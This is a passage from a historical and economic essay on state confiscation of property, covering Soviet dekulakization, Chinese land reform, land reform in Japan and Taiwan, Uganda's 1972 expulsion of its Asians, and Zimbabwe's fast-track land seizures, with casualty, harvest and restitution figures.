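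Kulaks' ability to work did not protect them, because the state could use their labor elsewhere, and it sent them to cut timber, dig mines and farm empty land. Siberian officials were willing to accept 75,000 families if the central government paid for their settlement, and it accused the officials of thinking only of the economic benefits. Some peasants fled to the towns with false papers before the police came, so the OGPU forbade village councils to issue documents to kulaks. More than 600,000 exiles escaped from the settlements between 1932 and 1940, though the police caught over a third of them.

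### Collective farms, livestock and grain

Other peasants had good reason to fear that they would be next, but this fear mainly helped the expropriators. Viola finds that officials increasingly used dekulakization to frighten the majority into joining collective farms. A family with one horse and a cow could lower its risk of deportation by joining and giving up its land and horse.

Peasants also fought back, in more than 13,000 mass disturbances in 1930. In March, Stalin blamed local officials for excessive zeal. Within a few months, the share of households on collective farms fell from more than half to about a quarter. The government then resumed pressuring peasants to join, and most had done so by 1933.

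Many owners slaughtered their animals to avoid handing them over. Between 1928 and 1933, the number of cattle fell from about 70 million to 38 million, and horses from about 33 million to 17 million. Officially, the grain harvest fell from 73 million metric tons in 1928 to just under 70 million in 1931, and the true figures were probably worse. But the amount the state took rose from about 11 million tons to nearly 23 million. Famine killed between 5.7 and 8.7 million people from 1930 to 1933, above all in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and the grain regions of Russia.

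Confiscation therefore caused heavy losses again, but this time they did not force the government to retreat. In 1921 the Bolsheviks had faced armed revolts with an exhausted army. By 1932 the police could seal off starving districts, and the government kept exporting grain. It had much less reason to fear the losses because it could pass them on to other people.

### Class labels and struggle meetings in China

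The Chinese Communist Party began confiscating landlords' estates in 1946, during its civil war with the Nationalists, and finished in most of the country by 1953. Alesina, Seror and colleagues digitized county records to measure the results in *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020). Before the reform, landlord households had about 6 acres per person, roughly six times as much as poor peasants. Many landlords worked some of the land themselves, so they were more like prosperous farmers than absentee owners of great plantations.

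Land reform in China usually began when a work team of party organizers arrived in a village. They lived with poor families, collected grievances and recruited activists. A committee then gave every household one of five labels: landlord, rich peasant, middle peasant, poor peasant or hired laborer. The labels depended mainly on land, but also on whether a family farmed for itself, hired workers or lived on rent. These distinctions were easy to get wrong or to abuse out of spite. In January 1948 the party leader Ren Bishi complained that activists in one village had classed more than a fifth of the households as landlords or rich peasants.

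The organizers next called "struggle meetings", where villagers publicly accused landlords, often beat them and sometimes killed them. The committee shared out the victims' land, animals, tools and often their houses and clothes. Alesina and colleagues cite an estimate that poorer peasants received 43 percent of China's farmland. The average Gini coefficient for land within a county fell from 0.5 to less than 0.1. In about two-thirds of the counties, poor peasants ended up with slightly more land per person than the former landlords. The landlords received no compensation, though the 1950 law allowed them an equal share of land to work themselves.

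The party could have sent soldiers to transfer the titles, but it wanted villagers to take part, and it criticized officials who tried to give out land peacefully from above. Many peasants were used to deferring to landlords, and organizers thought that shouting at one in public would break the habit. During the civil war, landlords had also returned to some villages behind Nationalist troops and taken revenge, so a man who had beaten his landlord could not easily change sides and needed a Communist victory to stay safe. The historian Frank Dikötter argues that Mao deliberately bound people to the party by involving them in killing. Other historians put more weight on existing anger about rents, debts and past abuse.

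Nobody kept a reliable count of the dead, and some estimates cover different years:

| Source of estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Benedict Stavis, political scientist | Several hundred thousand |
| US State Department, 1976 | About 1 million |
| Frank Dikötter | At least 1.5 to 2 million |
| R. J. Rummel, political scientist | About 4.5 million |

A separate campaign against "counterrevolutionaries" overlapped with the land reform from 1950, and some victims could be counted in either death toll. A senior police official reported in 1954 that the state had executed 712,000 people in that campaign. The highest estimates for land reform are the least reliable because they depend on assumptions about how many people died in a typical village.

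### The new owners lose their land

In mid-1955 about one rural household in seven belonged to a farming cooperative. By the end of 1956 nearly nine in ten belonged to "advanced" cooperatives, which owned the land and paid members only for their work. Some peasants had held their new title deeds for less than four years. The constitution of 1954 had promised to protect peasants' ownership of land, but the guarantee failed within about two years. Alesina and colleagues nevertheless date the end of private landownership to that constitution. In 1958 the party merged the cooperatives into huge communes, and the famine of 1959–1961 killed tens of millions of people.

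The people who had taken land had now lost their own, which is the risk described in the argument about the fear of being next. Yet there is little sign that this risk restrained anyone during the land reform. The party had told villagers that the land would be theirs, and a family with two acres could see that it was not part of the landlord class. Villagers also had little freedom to refuse, since defending a landlord could make them targets. The party's leaders did have a choice, but they controlled the army and had no farms to lose. In terms of the coalition model described earlier, they held more than half of the power and could turn on one partner after another.

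The Chinese Communist Party had long intended to collectivize farming, so smallholders might have lost their land even if the party had spared the landlords. But land reform made collectivization easier by destroying the families best placed to organize resistance and leaving officials with a list of every household's class. Russia's peasants had likewise divided the nobles' estates in 1917 and 1918, then lost their own fields to collectivization about twelve years later.

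### The grandchildren of the landlords

The party kept using the class labels long after the landlords had lost their land. The labels were originally based on wealth, but children inherited their father's label. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, officials held people with bad labels back from schools, jobs and party membership.

Alesina and colleagues tested whether this treatment had a lasting effect, using a 2010 national survey that asked people which label their family had received. Among adults in rural counties, they compared the descendants of landlords and rich peasants, about 5 percent of the sample, with other people of the same age in the same county.

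| | Parents, born 1940–1965 | Grandchildren, born 1966–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 10,430 | 9,844 |
| Income of elite descendants relative to others | 18% lower | 16% higher |
| Schooling of elite descendants relative to others | No advantage | 0.75 more years |

Private land ownership had ended, so the grandchildren could not have inherited land, and their parents had lost their advantage in schooling. Alesina and colleagues think families passed on knowledge, habits and connections instead. People from elite families read better than others with equal schooling, were more likely to say that effort leads to success, and worked longer hours. The differences in attitudes and hours were stronger among people who lived with their parents and absent among those whose parents had died early. The income advantage was larger in counties with strong kinship clans, which suggests that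 relatives helped too.

The survey could include only families that had survived and stayed in China. If the most prominent landlords died or fled to Taiwan, the remaining families may have been unusual. Alesina and colleagues conclude that neither violence nor migration explains the recovery, but a survey taken sixty years later cannot fully settle the question. They also estimate that a grandchild of the old elite had a 14.5 percent chance of being in the top tenth by income, against 14.1 percent in the United States. This comparison is less reliable because the American figure is extrapolated from studies of parents and children.

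Chinese elites had recovered before. The economist Carol Shiue finds that families who lost influence when the Ming dynasty fell in 1644 regained their position under the next dynasty, apparently in part by turning to careers based on the civil service examinations. The landlords' grandchildren also recovered through work that society rewarded, pulling ahead after 1978, when China reopened its universities to applicants on merit and allowed private business again. They did not get the land back, and their parents' generation had spent most of its working life poorer than its neighbors.

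### Paying landlords in Japan and Taiwan

Japan and Taiwan also broke up landlords' estates after the Second World War, but they paid the owners and did not organize violence against them. In Japan, the American occupation authorities pressed parliament to pass a strong land reform law in October 1946. The government bought all the farmland of absentee landlords. Landlords who lived in the village could keep only about one hectare of leased land, or four in Hokkaido. Tenants bought the rest, and the leased share of farmland fell from almost half to about a tenth.

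Rapid inflation destroyed most of the value of the Japanese landlords' compensation, because the government had fixed prices at the start and paid mainly in long-term bonds with interest below 4 percent. Some former owners sued, but in 1953 the Supreme Court ruled that they had received just compensation. Parliament voted former owners further payments in 1965. For many landlords the economic effect was close to confiscation, but they kept their homes, their remaining fields and their civil rights.

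Taiwan's terms gave owners better protection against inflation. The Nationalist government capped rents at 37.5 percent of the main crop in 1949. Under a law of 1953, landlords could keep about three hectares of average rice land, and the state bought the rest for 2.5 times its annual yield, or less than seven years' rent at the capped rate. It paid 70 percent of the price in bonds, payable in rice or sweet potatoes over ten years at 4 percent interest, and 30 percent in shares of four state companies. Many small landlords sold their shares cheaply, while a few large families used theirs to move into industry.

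Landlords in Japan and Taiwan had lost much of their political protection. American officials ran Japan's occupation, and the Nationalists had come from the mainland and owned almost no farmland on Taiwan. The Nationalists had done much less to reform landholding on the mainland, where many landlords supported them. Both governments also wanted farmers with secure titles who would not be drawn to communism, and they did not take the land back from the tenants who bought it.

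## The expulsion of Uganda's Asians in 1972

Unlike the Japanese and Taiwanese landlords, who lost land but could stay in their homes, Uganda's Asians had to leave the country. East Africans used "Asians" to mean people of Indian and Pakistani descent. They ran much of Uganda's trade and industry, and many held British passports. In 1972, President Idi Amin gave them three months to leave. Their skills and passports helped them start again abroad but did not protect their property, and Amin's government took nearly everything they left behind.

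### How Asians came to dominate trade

In the 1890s Britain brought about 32,000 Indians to East Africa to build a railway. Most did not settle, but traders followed, mainly from Gujarat in western India, and opened shops along the line. Colonial law then held back African competitors. *The new position of East Africa's Asians* (Tandon and Raphael, 1973, revised 1984) lists some of the rules. Africans in Uganda could not own cotton ginneries, and credit ordinances discouraged banks from lending to them. A 1938 ordinance limited where Asians could trade in the countryside, supposedly to protect Africans, but it strengthened their hold on the towns.

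In the African Economic History Network's *Reconstructing Income Inequality in a Colonial Cash Crop Economy*, Michiel de Haas estimates that in the 1930s, compared with the average African household, the average Asian household earned close to 30 times as much and the average European household about 60 times as much. Overall inequality was still low for colonial Africa, because most African families had land and grew their own food.

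The 1969 census counted 74,308 Asians, a little under 1 percent of the population. Estimates of their share of the economy are much less reliable. Uganda Forum's *Ugandan/British Asians*, an undated compilation, puts their share of retail trade at about 90 percent by 1962. Nation's *Years after exile, Ugandan Indians regain status of economic pillars* puts their share of both businesses and tax revenue at 90 percent in 1972, and The Economist's *From Kampala to the Cabinet Room* repeats the tax figure. Neither article gives a source for the tax figure.

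The 90 percent tax figure is hard to believe as a measure of who bore the taxes. African farmers grew the coffee and cotton that brought in about two-thirds of Uganda's export earnings in 1970, and *Taxation and Inequality in Uganda, 1900–1964* (Jamal 1978) notes that writers on the colonial period had long described the tax burden on Africans as heavy. The figure may refer to money that Asian firms handed to the treasury, including duties they had passed on to African customers.

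### Boycott, licenses and nationalization

In 1959 a businessman named Augustine Kamya led the first large campaign against Asian traders, a seven-month boycott of their shops. African businessmen took over small trading centers and transport services, but about 10,000 African workers lost their jobs, and some peasants who broke the boycott had their farms burned. The minority's competitors gained the most from driving it out, as in the German cities where Protestants entered moneylending.

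At independence in 1962, Asians who were not automatically citizens had two years to register as citizens. Many waited until the last months, which African politicians took as a sign of disloyalty. The government then stopped processing about 12,000 applications. By 1969 only 25,657 Asians were recorded as citizens. That year President Milton Obote's government required non-citizens to obtain work permits and trading licenses. It also expelled about 30,000 Kenyans in 1969 and 1970, so Asians were not the first group Uganda expelled.

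On May 1, 1970, Obote announced that the state would take a 60 percent stake in more than 80 companies and pay for the shares out of the companies' future profits. Shell, BP and the banks had the leverage to bargain for better terms. *We will pay compensation from future profits*, a study based on British and World Bank archives, describes how the British government negotiated covertly with international agencies to help UK companies. Local Asian firms had no such help, and some Asians welcomed Amin's coup in January 1971 because they resented the plan. Amin soon abandoned most of the plan.

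### Ninety days

In October 1971 Amin ordered a count of all Asians and made them put their thumbprints on the forms. At a conference that December he accused them of smuggling, overcharging, bribing officials and keeping apart from Africans. Asian leaders answered each charge in writing.

On August 4, 1972, Idi Amin announced that Asians with British passports had three months to leave and that Britain would have to look after them. He added citizens of India, Pakistan and Bangladesh on August 9. On August 19 he appeared to include Asians with Ugandan citizenship, but he exempted them three days later after protests at home and abroad.

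The exemption gave citizens little protection. They had to prove their status, and officials withdrew the papers of an estimated 15,000 people, supposedly for lacking documents such as birth certificates. Some recovered British nationality, while others became stateless. Soldiers' violence frightened away many whose papers were in order. In November, Amin said that any citizens who remained would go to the countryside to farm.

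Many families assumed at first that Amin was bluffing and lost weeks they could have used to prepare. Emigrants could take £55 in cash, down from £2,500 before the order, and about 220 kilograms of belongings. They often kept less. Praful Purohit, whose testimony appears in The National Archives' *Ugandan Asians*, passed through five to seven checkpoints on the way to the airport, where soldiers took whatever they liked at gunpoint.

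Tandon and Raphael give these figures for where people went:

| Destination | People |
|---|---|
| Britain | 27,140 |
| India | 10,000 |
| Canada | 6,000 |
| United Nations camps in Europe and Morocco | 4,000 |
| United States | 1,000 |
| Pakistan | 1,000 |

Other counts differ, especially for India. Ugandan officials still speak of 80,000 expelled, more than the 1969 census counted. Thousands had already emigrated by August 1972, and Tandon and Raphael think no more than 50,000 remained. Very few were left when Amin fell in 1979.

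### Who received the property

The Asians left behind 5,655 firms, ranches, farms and estates. The government allocated 5,443 of them to individuals and most of the rest to public bodies. The state-owned Uganda Development Corporation got some of the largest enterprises but lacked the technicians and managers to run them. A few experienced African businessmen received shops, but soldiers and officials benefited most.

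A law of 1973 created the Departed Asians' Property Custodian Board to manage what the owners had left. Peterson explains in *Idi Amin's 'economic war'* that the board allocated houses and business premises to African tenants. Tenants who lost favor could lose their shops. Abdallah Nasur, the governor of Central Province, made surprise visits to businesses, closed them for breaking sometimes unwritten rules, and gave them to other people. Tenants remained insecure after Amin's rule ended. A Ugandan government report quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Cronies Vie for Asian Property Rights* found that different people benefited each time the regime changed. One tenant was five years behind on the two dollars a month he or she owed the board.

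The seizures spread beyond Asians. On August 16, 1972, Amin said European businesses would be next, and he later took British ones. In September he gave a state corporation a monopoly over imports and exports, and his government fixed the prices that shopkeepers could charge. From 1975 a military tribunal could have people shot for hoarding or profiteering. It mainly targeted petty traders and market women without connections. It once ordered the execution of two dozen men for trying to smuggle 500 bags of coffee.

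An African shopkeeper in 1972 had reason to fear what would follow, but little way of knowing it. Ancestry seemed to mark the victims clearly, Amin presented the expulsion as the liberation of black Ugandans, and the later charges were for breaking trade rules that did not yet exist in 1972.

### What the expulsion cost Uganda

Manufacturing output fell from 740 million shillings in 1972 to 254 million in 1979. Belshaw and Stent's *Import Substituting Products* reports that sugar output fell from 152,418 tonnes in 1968 to 40,033 in 1974, and one of the three mills closed in 1973. Sugar exports had already halved within a year of their 1969 peak, and Uganda had been importing large amounts of sugar since 1971, so the expulsion can explain only part of the decline. Textiles are better evidence of the expulsion's effect. A study published by the Commonwealth found that the textile industry met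 the country's needs and exported a good deal until 1972, then declined.

Uganda's total output fell by about 5 percent between 1972 and 1975, a more gradual decline than The Economist suggests when it writes that the economy "all but collapsed". The World Bank estimated that output fell by an average of about 1 percent a year from the early 1970s through 1978. Since the population was growing by more than 3 percent a year, income per person fell by about a quarter.

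The government also lost many of its urban taxpayers. The Daily Monitor's *Aftermath of the Asian expulsion on Uganda's economy* argues that this moved the tax burden onto farmers, who responded by refusing to grow cash crops.

Coffee and cotton did not depend on Asian growers, and *The Ugandan Economy Amin's Preoccupation with Army Threat to Viability*, a newspaper analysis from November 1972, predicted that production would survive the Asians' departure. Its main concern was finding mechanics for the cotton gins. Farmers nevertheless turned from export crops to food, and the loss of Asian skills cannot have been the only cause. They had other reasons to switch under Amin, including controlled prices and a shortage of things to buy.

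Military spending, arbitrary violence and the departure of other foreigners would have damaged the economy even if the Asians had stayed. Daily Monitor's *Asian expulsion plunges economy into a tailspin* adds that Uganda would have faced the debt crisis that hit much of Africa anyway. But prices suggest that the expulsion quickly did serious harm. The price of a cup of tea in Kampala rose from 3.50 shillings in 1972 to 10 shillings in October 1973, before the oil shock could have had much effect.

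Some of the other causes were also consequences of the expulsion. Britain froze a £10.4 million loan in response, and Uganda's government tightened price controls after goods became scarce. Subtracting the effects of military rule and lost aid from the total would therefore understate the cost of the expulsion.

### Why their protections failed

In 1972 Asians with British passports could go to Britain, but not easily. They could enter freely until 1968, when Parliament restricted entry for those without a parent or grandparent born there. Britain at first admitted only 1,500 of these families a year. When Amin gave his expulsion order, a British minister, Geoffrey Rippon, flew to Uganda to ask him to withdraw it or extend the deadline, perhaps to two years. Britain also asked its remaining overseas territories to take some of the refugees, but only the Falkland Islands responded positively.

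Britain was thus trying mainly to limit or delay the refugees' arrival, and it did much less for their property than it had for its companies in 1970. In the 1980s the Foreign Secretary ended direct talks with Uganda about compensation and left owners to pursue their own claims. Three elderly Asians challenged that decision, but the High Court in London ruled that it had no jurisdiction. The refugees' British passports may even have made expulsion easier, since Amin could present it as sending Britain's citizens home. Ugandan papers were no better protection, and 15,000 people lost theirs.

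Uganda's need for the Asians' skills did not stop Amin either. He exempted some professions, then withdrew the exemptions. British ministers suspected that tribal disputes had weakened him and that he wanted to regain popular support, according to a secret Cabinet minute of August 8. If they were right, he was weighing an immediate political gain against economic losses that would come later and fall largely on other people.

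Rich Asians were able to move some money abroad by overstating the cost of imports or understating their receipts from exports, and keeping the difference in London or Switzerland. Tandon and Raphael think insecurity drove them to it. But the practice gave some basis to Amin's charge that Asians were robbing the country of foreign currency, and it didn't help shopkeepers whose wealth was in their stock and buildings.

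Few Ugandans defended the Asians. The students' union objected to expelling citizens, which may have helped to change the official order. Mahmood Mamdani, a scholar who was among those expelled, returned in 1979 and asked most of the Ugandans he met about the expulsion. He wrote in the London Review of Books (2022) that most were troubled by how Amin had carried it out, not by the decision itself. People may have been unwilling to tell an expellee that they approved, so support could have been wider than his conversations suggest.

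### Kenya and Tanzania

Kenya and Tanzania had Asian minorities and a colonial history similar to Uganda's, so they offer a better comparison than most in this subject. Both put Asians under heavy pressure, but neither carried out a general expulsion.

From 1967, Kenya required non-citizens in a growing number of occupations to hold temporary work permits, and restricted where they could trade and what they could sell. Small shopkeepers and clerks had to leave first. Large Asian firms often survived by taking on African partners, including ministers and senior civil servants, who had a financial interest in protecting the firms.

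Tanzania nationalized banks, wholesale trade and much of industry. In April 1971 it took all rented buildings worth more than 100,000 shillings, or about £5,800. President Julius Nyerere had fought to open his party to all races, and his finance minister, Amir Jamal, was Asian. The state continued to employ Asians to run what it had taken.

| | Asians around independence | Early 1970s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
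| Kenya | 176,613 (1962) | About 105,000 (1973) | −41% |
| Tanzania | 88,700 (1961) | About 52,000 (1971) | −41% |
| Uganda before the order | 77,400 (1961) | About 50,000 (1972) | −35% |

Before August 1972, Uganda had lost a smaller share of its Asians than its neighbors had. Someone comparing the three countries in 1971 would have had little reason to think Uganda was the most dangerous for them.

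Tandon and Raphael thought that economic need and British pressure had held East African governments back. Both applied to Uganda too, so they cannot explain why only Uganda expelled its Asians. The rulers' interests explain more. Kenya's leaders made money with Asian partners, and Tanzania's were committed to dividing people by class instead of race. Amin had neither reason for restraint, and he needed to reward his army.

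Neighboring countries didn't follow Amin's example, though many Africans there applauded him. In January 1973 Britain warned that it would not accept another expelled community, and that year Kenya's president, Jomo Kenyatta, publicly promised to protect everyone's property. Tandon predicted the same year that Asians would eventually have to leave Africa. Crowds looted many Asian shops during a failed coup in Nairobi in 1982, and rich families sent their children to school in England. But in 1984 Raphael found that Asians in Kenya were prospering and that those with British passports were not seeking entry vouchers.

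### Recovering the property

A law passed in the early 1980s let former owners reclaim their property or directed the state to sell it, but little happened for a decade. The Thomson Reuters Foundation reports that restitution began in earnest in the 1990s, after the World Bank made it a condition of lending and President Yoweri Museveni started courting Asian investors. The properties were then worth an estimated $1 billion. Uganda's need for loans thus made the World Bank an effective protector of the former owners, about twenty years after they had lost their property.

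Owners had to evict the occupants themselves. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that they had recovered about 2,000 properties by August 1993. A Kampala businesswoman told the paper that some people had burned buildings rather than give them up.

Muhoozi (2025), in *Custodian Board decries fraud in departed Asians' property compensation*, gives the board's count of the 8,909 properties under its mandate:

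| Status in September 2025 | Properties |
|---|---|
| Returned with a certificate | 2,438 |
| Returned by letter | 1,623 |
| Disposed of by the government | 1,547 |
| Unclaimed and listed for sale | 2,445 |
| Not in any of these groups | 856 |

On these figures, claimants have recovered about 46 percent of the properties. The number of unclaimed properties is uncertain, with estimates from lawyers, former officials and community leaders ranging from 200 to 4,000.

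The person who recovered a building was also not always its owner. Many families gave agents power of attorney and never came back. Amin Visram, who was 13 when his family fled to Canada, told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that they had received $5,000 for one of their three houses and nothing for the others. Daily Monitor's *Punish those who took departed Asians property* reported that a parliamentary inquiry had found 637 properties that claimants had repossessed although the registered owners had not returned to Uganda as the law required. In July 2022 a judge ruled that the inquiry had exceeded its powers by reopening cases that courts had already settled.

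Some owners accepted money instead. By December 2005 Uganda had compensated 119 Asians with a total of 1.7 billion shillings, according to The Independent (Uganda), and it paid others through Britain, Canada and the United Nations refugee agency. Anyone who took compensation had to refund it before reclaiming a building, but the inquiry found that some people had kept both the money and the building.

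The board still had no complete register of its properties in March 2026, its head conceded to legislators, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Custodian Board on the spot over departed Asian properties inventory* (2026). The auditor general reported that officials had not yet valued more than 115 properties whose owners had received compensation through the British High Commission in 1999. Parliament has stopped the government from dissolving the board until it produces an inventory.

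### Starting again in Britain

Britain had admitted 38,500 Ugandan Asians by the end of the first year, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *50th Anniversary of the Expulsion of Asians from Uganda* (2022). About 22,000 passed through 16 temporary centers, many of them disused military bases with poor conditions. Officials discouraged the refugees from settling in "red areas" that already had many immigrants. Leicester's council advertised in a Ugandan newspaper to keep them away, but thousands moved there and revived the Belgrave Road shopping district.

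Some families remained apart for a long time. A husband who had taken Ugandan citizenship could be stateless in a camp in Austria while his wife, who had kept her British nationality, lived in England. In September 1973 *The Times* reported that 250 families in Britain were still without their fathers.

Work was easier to find than housing. Within three months of the first arrivals, 1,000 employers had offered the refugees jobs, and The Economist now ranks Ugandan Asians among Britain's most successful immigrant groups. Older people often had a harder time. The magazine describes one couple who spoke little English and went from having servants and chauffeurs in Uganda to living in a spartan camp in Wales.

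About ten years after his conversations with Ugandans, Mamdani asked Asian friends, former neighbors and schoolmates in both countries whether they would want to go back to the years before the expulsion. More than 90 percent said no. The people he could still find may have done better than average, and most had by then spent nearly two decades building other lives.

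## Zimbabwe's fast-track land reform

Zimbabwe's white farmers had a constitutional protection that Uganda's Asians lacked. For ten years after independence in 1980, the government had to buy most of the land it wanted from willing sellers. Most white farmers kept their farms for ten years after that protection expired. The government began taking the farms in 2000, when many farmers were openly backing an opposition party with a real chance of winning power.

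### The land and the guarantee

Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company occupied the country in 1890 and gave its settlers large farms. A law of 1930 barred Africans from buying land outside small designated areas, and white governments moved many black families onto crowded reserves. Southall (2011), in *Too Soon to Tell?*, gives the division of farmland under a law of 1969, from which the average holdings follow:

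| | Million hectares | Farms or families | Average size in hectares |
|---|---|---|---|
| White farmers and estates | 15.5 | 6,000 | 2,600 |
| Black small-scale commercial farmers | 1.4 | 8,500 | 165 |
| Other black families | 16.4 | 700,000 | 23 |

Whites were about 3 percent of the population, but white farmers had most of the best land and, at independence, grew 90 percent of the food sold in the country.

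Black guerrillas had fought the white government largely over land. The Lancaster House Agreement of December 1979 ended the war and settled the terms of a new constitution. Under it, the government could force landowners to sell only in limited circumstances, and had to pay them promptly in money they could take abroad. For ten years, changing these protections required a unanimous vote in the lower house, where whites held 20 of the 100 seats until 1987. Britain agreed to pay half the cost of buying land for resettlement.

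In 1982 Robert Mugabe's government planned to resettle 162,000 families within two years. By 2000 it had resettled 75,000. Officials blamed rising land prices, drought, a shortage of money and farmers who offered only poor land. Southall adds that members of the political elite were more interested in getting farms for themselves.

The guarantee lapsed in 1990, so it cannot be the only reason the government held back. A 1992 law made compulsory purchase easier, yet no mass seizure followed for eight years. White farmers still earned much of the country's foreign currency, mainly from tobacco, and foreign donors wanted the government to keep paying for land. The farmers had also mostly stayed out of politics since independence, so the ruling party, ZANU-PF, lost few votes by leaving them alone.

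### Why the restraint ended

In 1997 veterans of the guerrilla war held angry protests over their poverty. Mugabe promised them pensions, one-time payments and land, although the budget had no money for these, and the currency crashed that November. The same month, the government listed 1,488 farms it intended to buy. Britain's new Labour government denied that it had any special duty to pay for them.

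Trade unionists and other critics of the government founded the Movement for Democratic Change (MDC) in 1999. Many white farmers donated to it, and state television showed some of them writing checks at a party meeting. In February 2000, voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take land without paying for it. Turnout was just over 20 percent, and 45 percent voted in favor. It was Mugabe's first defeat in a national vote, and a parliamentary election was due within months.

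The farmers had become political rivals as well as landowners, and they employed several hundred thousand people whose votes ZANU-PF feared losing. This fits Albertus's argument that rulers take land to ruin powerful opponents. Mahmood Mamdani, a scholar expelled from Uganda in 1972, puts more weight on popular demand. According to Southall, Mamdani holds that large numbers of peasants wanted the land and supported Mugabe for providing it. Both explanations can be true, since the demand for land was old but the government acted on it only when its own power was at risk.

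### Occupations and courts

Within weeks of the referendum, war veterans were leading groups onto white-owned farms. Some critics argue that the army and security services organized the occupations. *Zimbabwe's land reform* (Scoones, Marongwe and colleagues, 2011) found that some groups were mostly poor villagers from nearby and others were organized veterans, though the ruling party and the army supported the movement as a whole. In 2000, attackers killed several white farmers and many more opposition supporters.

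In July 2000 the government announced its "fast-track" program, which formalized the land seizures that occupiers had begun. The government changed the law so that it would owe owners compensation only for improvements, such as buildings and dams, unless Britain set up a fund to pay for the land. In mid-2002 it ordered 2,900 of the remaining 4,500 farmers to stop farming by August 8 and then leave.

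Zimbabwe's Supreme Court at first ruled against the program. War veterans stormed the court building, and the government pushed the chief justice, Anthony Gubbay, into early retirement. Under his successor, Godfrey Chidyausiku, the court upheld the program. A 2005 constitutional amendment barred owners from challenging a seizure in court. Southall cites a 2010 investigation by the news service ZimOnline that named Chidyausiku among 16 senior judges with large farms.

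One farmer, Mike Campbell, held a 1999 certificate stating that the government had no interest in his land. When the government took the farm anyway, he and 78 others turned to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc. In November 2008 the judges found unanimously that Zimbabwe had denied the farmers access to its courts and owed them fair compensation. They also found, by four to one, that it had discriminated by race. Zimbabwe refused to comply. Rather than confront its government, the region's leaders suspended the tribunal in 2010 and later decided that individuals could no longer bring cases to it.

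By 2009 the government had handed out more than 4,500 farms covering 7.6 million hectares, a fifth of the country. About 145,000 households received small farms under the A1 model, and 16,500 received larger commercial plots under the A2 model. Scoones and colleagues cite an estimate that perhaps 200 white commercial farmers were still operating. Large sugar estates owned by South African companies mostly survived. They were harder to divide than ordinary farms, and South Africa was an important ally.

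### Harvests, exports and national output

Tobacco, the main export crop, and maize, the staple food, followed different paths. Official figures, rounded, show:

| Year | Tobacco sold (million kg) | Maize harvest (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 237 | 2.1 |
| 2002 | 166 | 0.6 |
| 2005 | 73 | 0.9 |
| 2008 | 49 | 0.5 |
| 2014 | 216 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 232 | 0.7 |
| 2025 | 355 | 2.2 |
| 2026 | 357 | 2.7 |

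The 2026 tobacco crop was a record, but the average price fell from about $3.30 to $2.49 a kilogram, according to Xinhua's *Zimbabwe ends 2026 tobacco marketing season with record harvest* (2026). The government put the maize harvest at 2.68 million tonnes, and Xinhua's *Zimbabwe's maize output reaches 2.68 mln tonnes in 2026* (2026) gives the area planted as 1.96 million hectares. The yield was therefore only about 1.4 tonnes per hectare, so the recovery owed much to the large area planted. The harvest may also be smaller than officials say. In August 2026 they denied a claim that a maize shortage had closed 24 mills, according to *Govt rejects claim Blue Ribbon, 23 millers shut down over maize shortage* (2026).

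Harvests of some crops fell after the seizures, while others rose. Scoones and colleagues compared average harvests in 2001–2009 with those of the 1990s. Tobacco was down 43 percent, maize 31 percent and wheat 27 percent, but cotton was up 13 percent, and sorghum and millet were up 163 percent. Smallholders could grow sorghum and millet with little equipment.

Exports of goods fell from about $2.2 billion in 2000 to $1.7 billion in 2008, then passed $7 billion in the early 2020s. Gold and platinum account for much of that increase, so it is poor evidence of how farming has fared. National output, adjusted for inflation, fell by about half between 2000 and 2008 and did not recover until the mid-2010s, when the population was much larger. *2027 National Budget Presentation* (Kamba 2026), a post on the ruling party's website, puts public debt at $22.2 billion, or 33.4 percent of GDP. The implied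 GDP of about $66 billion is not comparable with the 2000 figure, which was a tenth as large, because Zimbabwe has since changed how it measures output.

### What caused the collapse

The government has blamed drought and Western sanctions. Drought clearly reduces maize harvests, as it did in 2002 and 2024. But after an even worse drought cut the harvest to under 0.4 million tonnes in 1992, farmers brought in about 2 million the following year. Maize did not rebound like that after 2002, and tobacco sales also stayed low for years regardless of rainfall.

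Sanctions are a weaker explanation. The United States and the European Union imposed travel bans on Zimbabwean leaders and froze their assets, and a 2001 US law required American officials to oppose new loans to Zimbabwe from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Both institutions had already stopped lending because Zimbabwe had fallen behind on its repayments.

Other economists stress the loss of skills and collateral. The departing farmers knew how to grow and cure fine tobacco, and many took that knowledge to Zambia. White farmers had also been able to mortgage their land to buy seed and fertilizer, but the new farmers had only state permits, which banks would not accept as security.

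Inflation was another factor. The government had run large deficits since it paid veterans in 1997 and intervened in the Congo war in 1998. It printed money to cover them, and by late 2008 prices were doubling daily. It also made exporters exchange some of their earnings at an artificially low rate, which acted as a heavy tax on tobacco.

The later recovery in tobacco sales helps to separate these causes. In early 2009 Zimbabweans abandoned their currency for the US dollar, and tobacco sales roughly doubled from 2009 to 2010, although the white farmers had not come back and the new ones still had no title deeds. This suggests that inflation had been causing much of the damage by then. Inflation does not explain the early losses, since tobacco sales had already fallen by almost two-thirds by 2003, when most white growers had gone but the worst inflation was years away.

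The recovery also shows that the skills were scarce but replaceable. Before 2000 a few thousand large farms grew nearly all the tobacco. Siamilandu's *Tobacco output set for record harvest* reports that there are now more than 135,000 growers, about 85 percent of them smallholders. They did not beat the 2000 production record until 2018. Lacking collateral, they borrowed from tobacco merchants, who supply seed and fertilizer in return for a claim on the crop. NewsDay's *Tobacco sales pass US$882 million* reports that farmers sold only 30 million kilograms of the 2026 crop, less than a tenth, at auction and the rest under such contracts.

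### The resettled farmers of Masvingo

Scoones and colleagues followed 400 households at 16 sites in Masvingo, a dry southeastern province, for up to ten years, and counted only about 5 percent as well-connected elites. They were testing the claim, reported by many journalists and scholars, that the land had gone to Mugabe's cronies, who let it lie idle. About half of the households had come from other rural areas and 18 percent from towns, mostly people who had been poor, out of work or badly paid. Another 16.5 percent were headed by civil servants and 3.7 percent by members of the security services.

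Local farmers ranked their neighbors by success, using their own criteria. By this ranking, a little over half of the households were doing well, by farming or by combining farming with other work. About a tenth were giving up or had left. Families had invested an average of more than $2,000 each, although many held only a permit and some had none. Small farms did better than large ones. Households in A1 villages had cleared 3.8 of their 4.6 hectares for crops, while those on unirrigated A2 farms had cleared 8.7 of 232.

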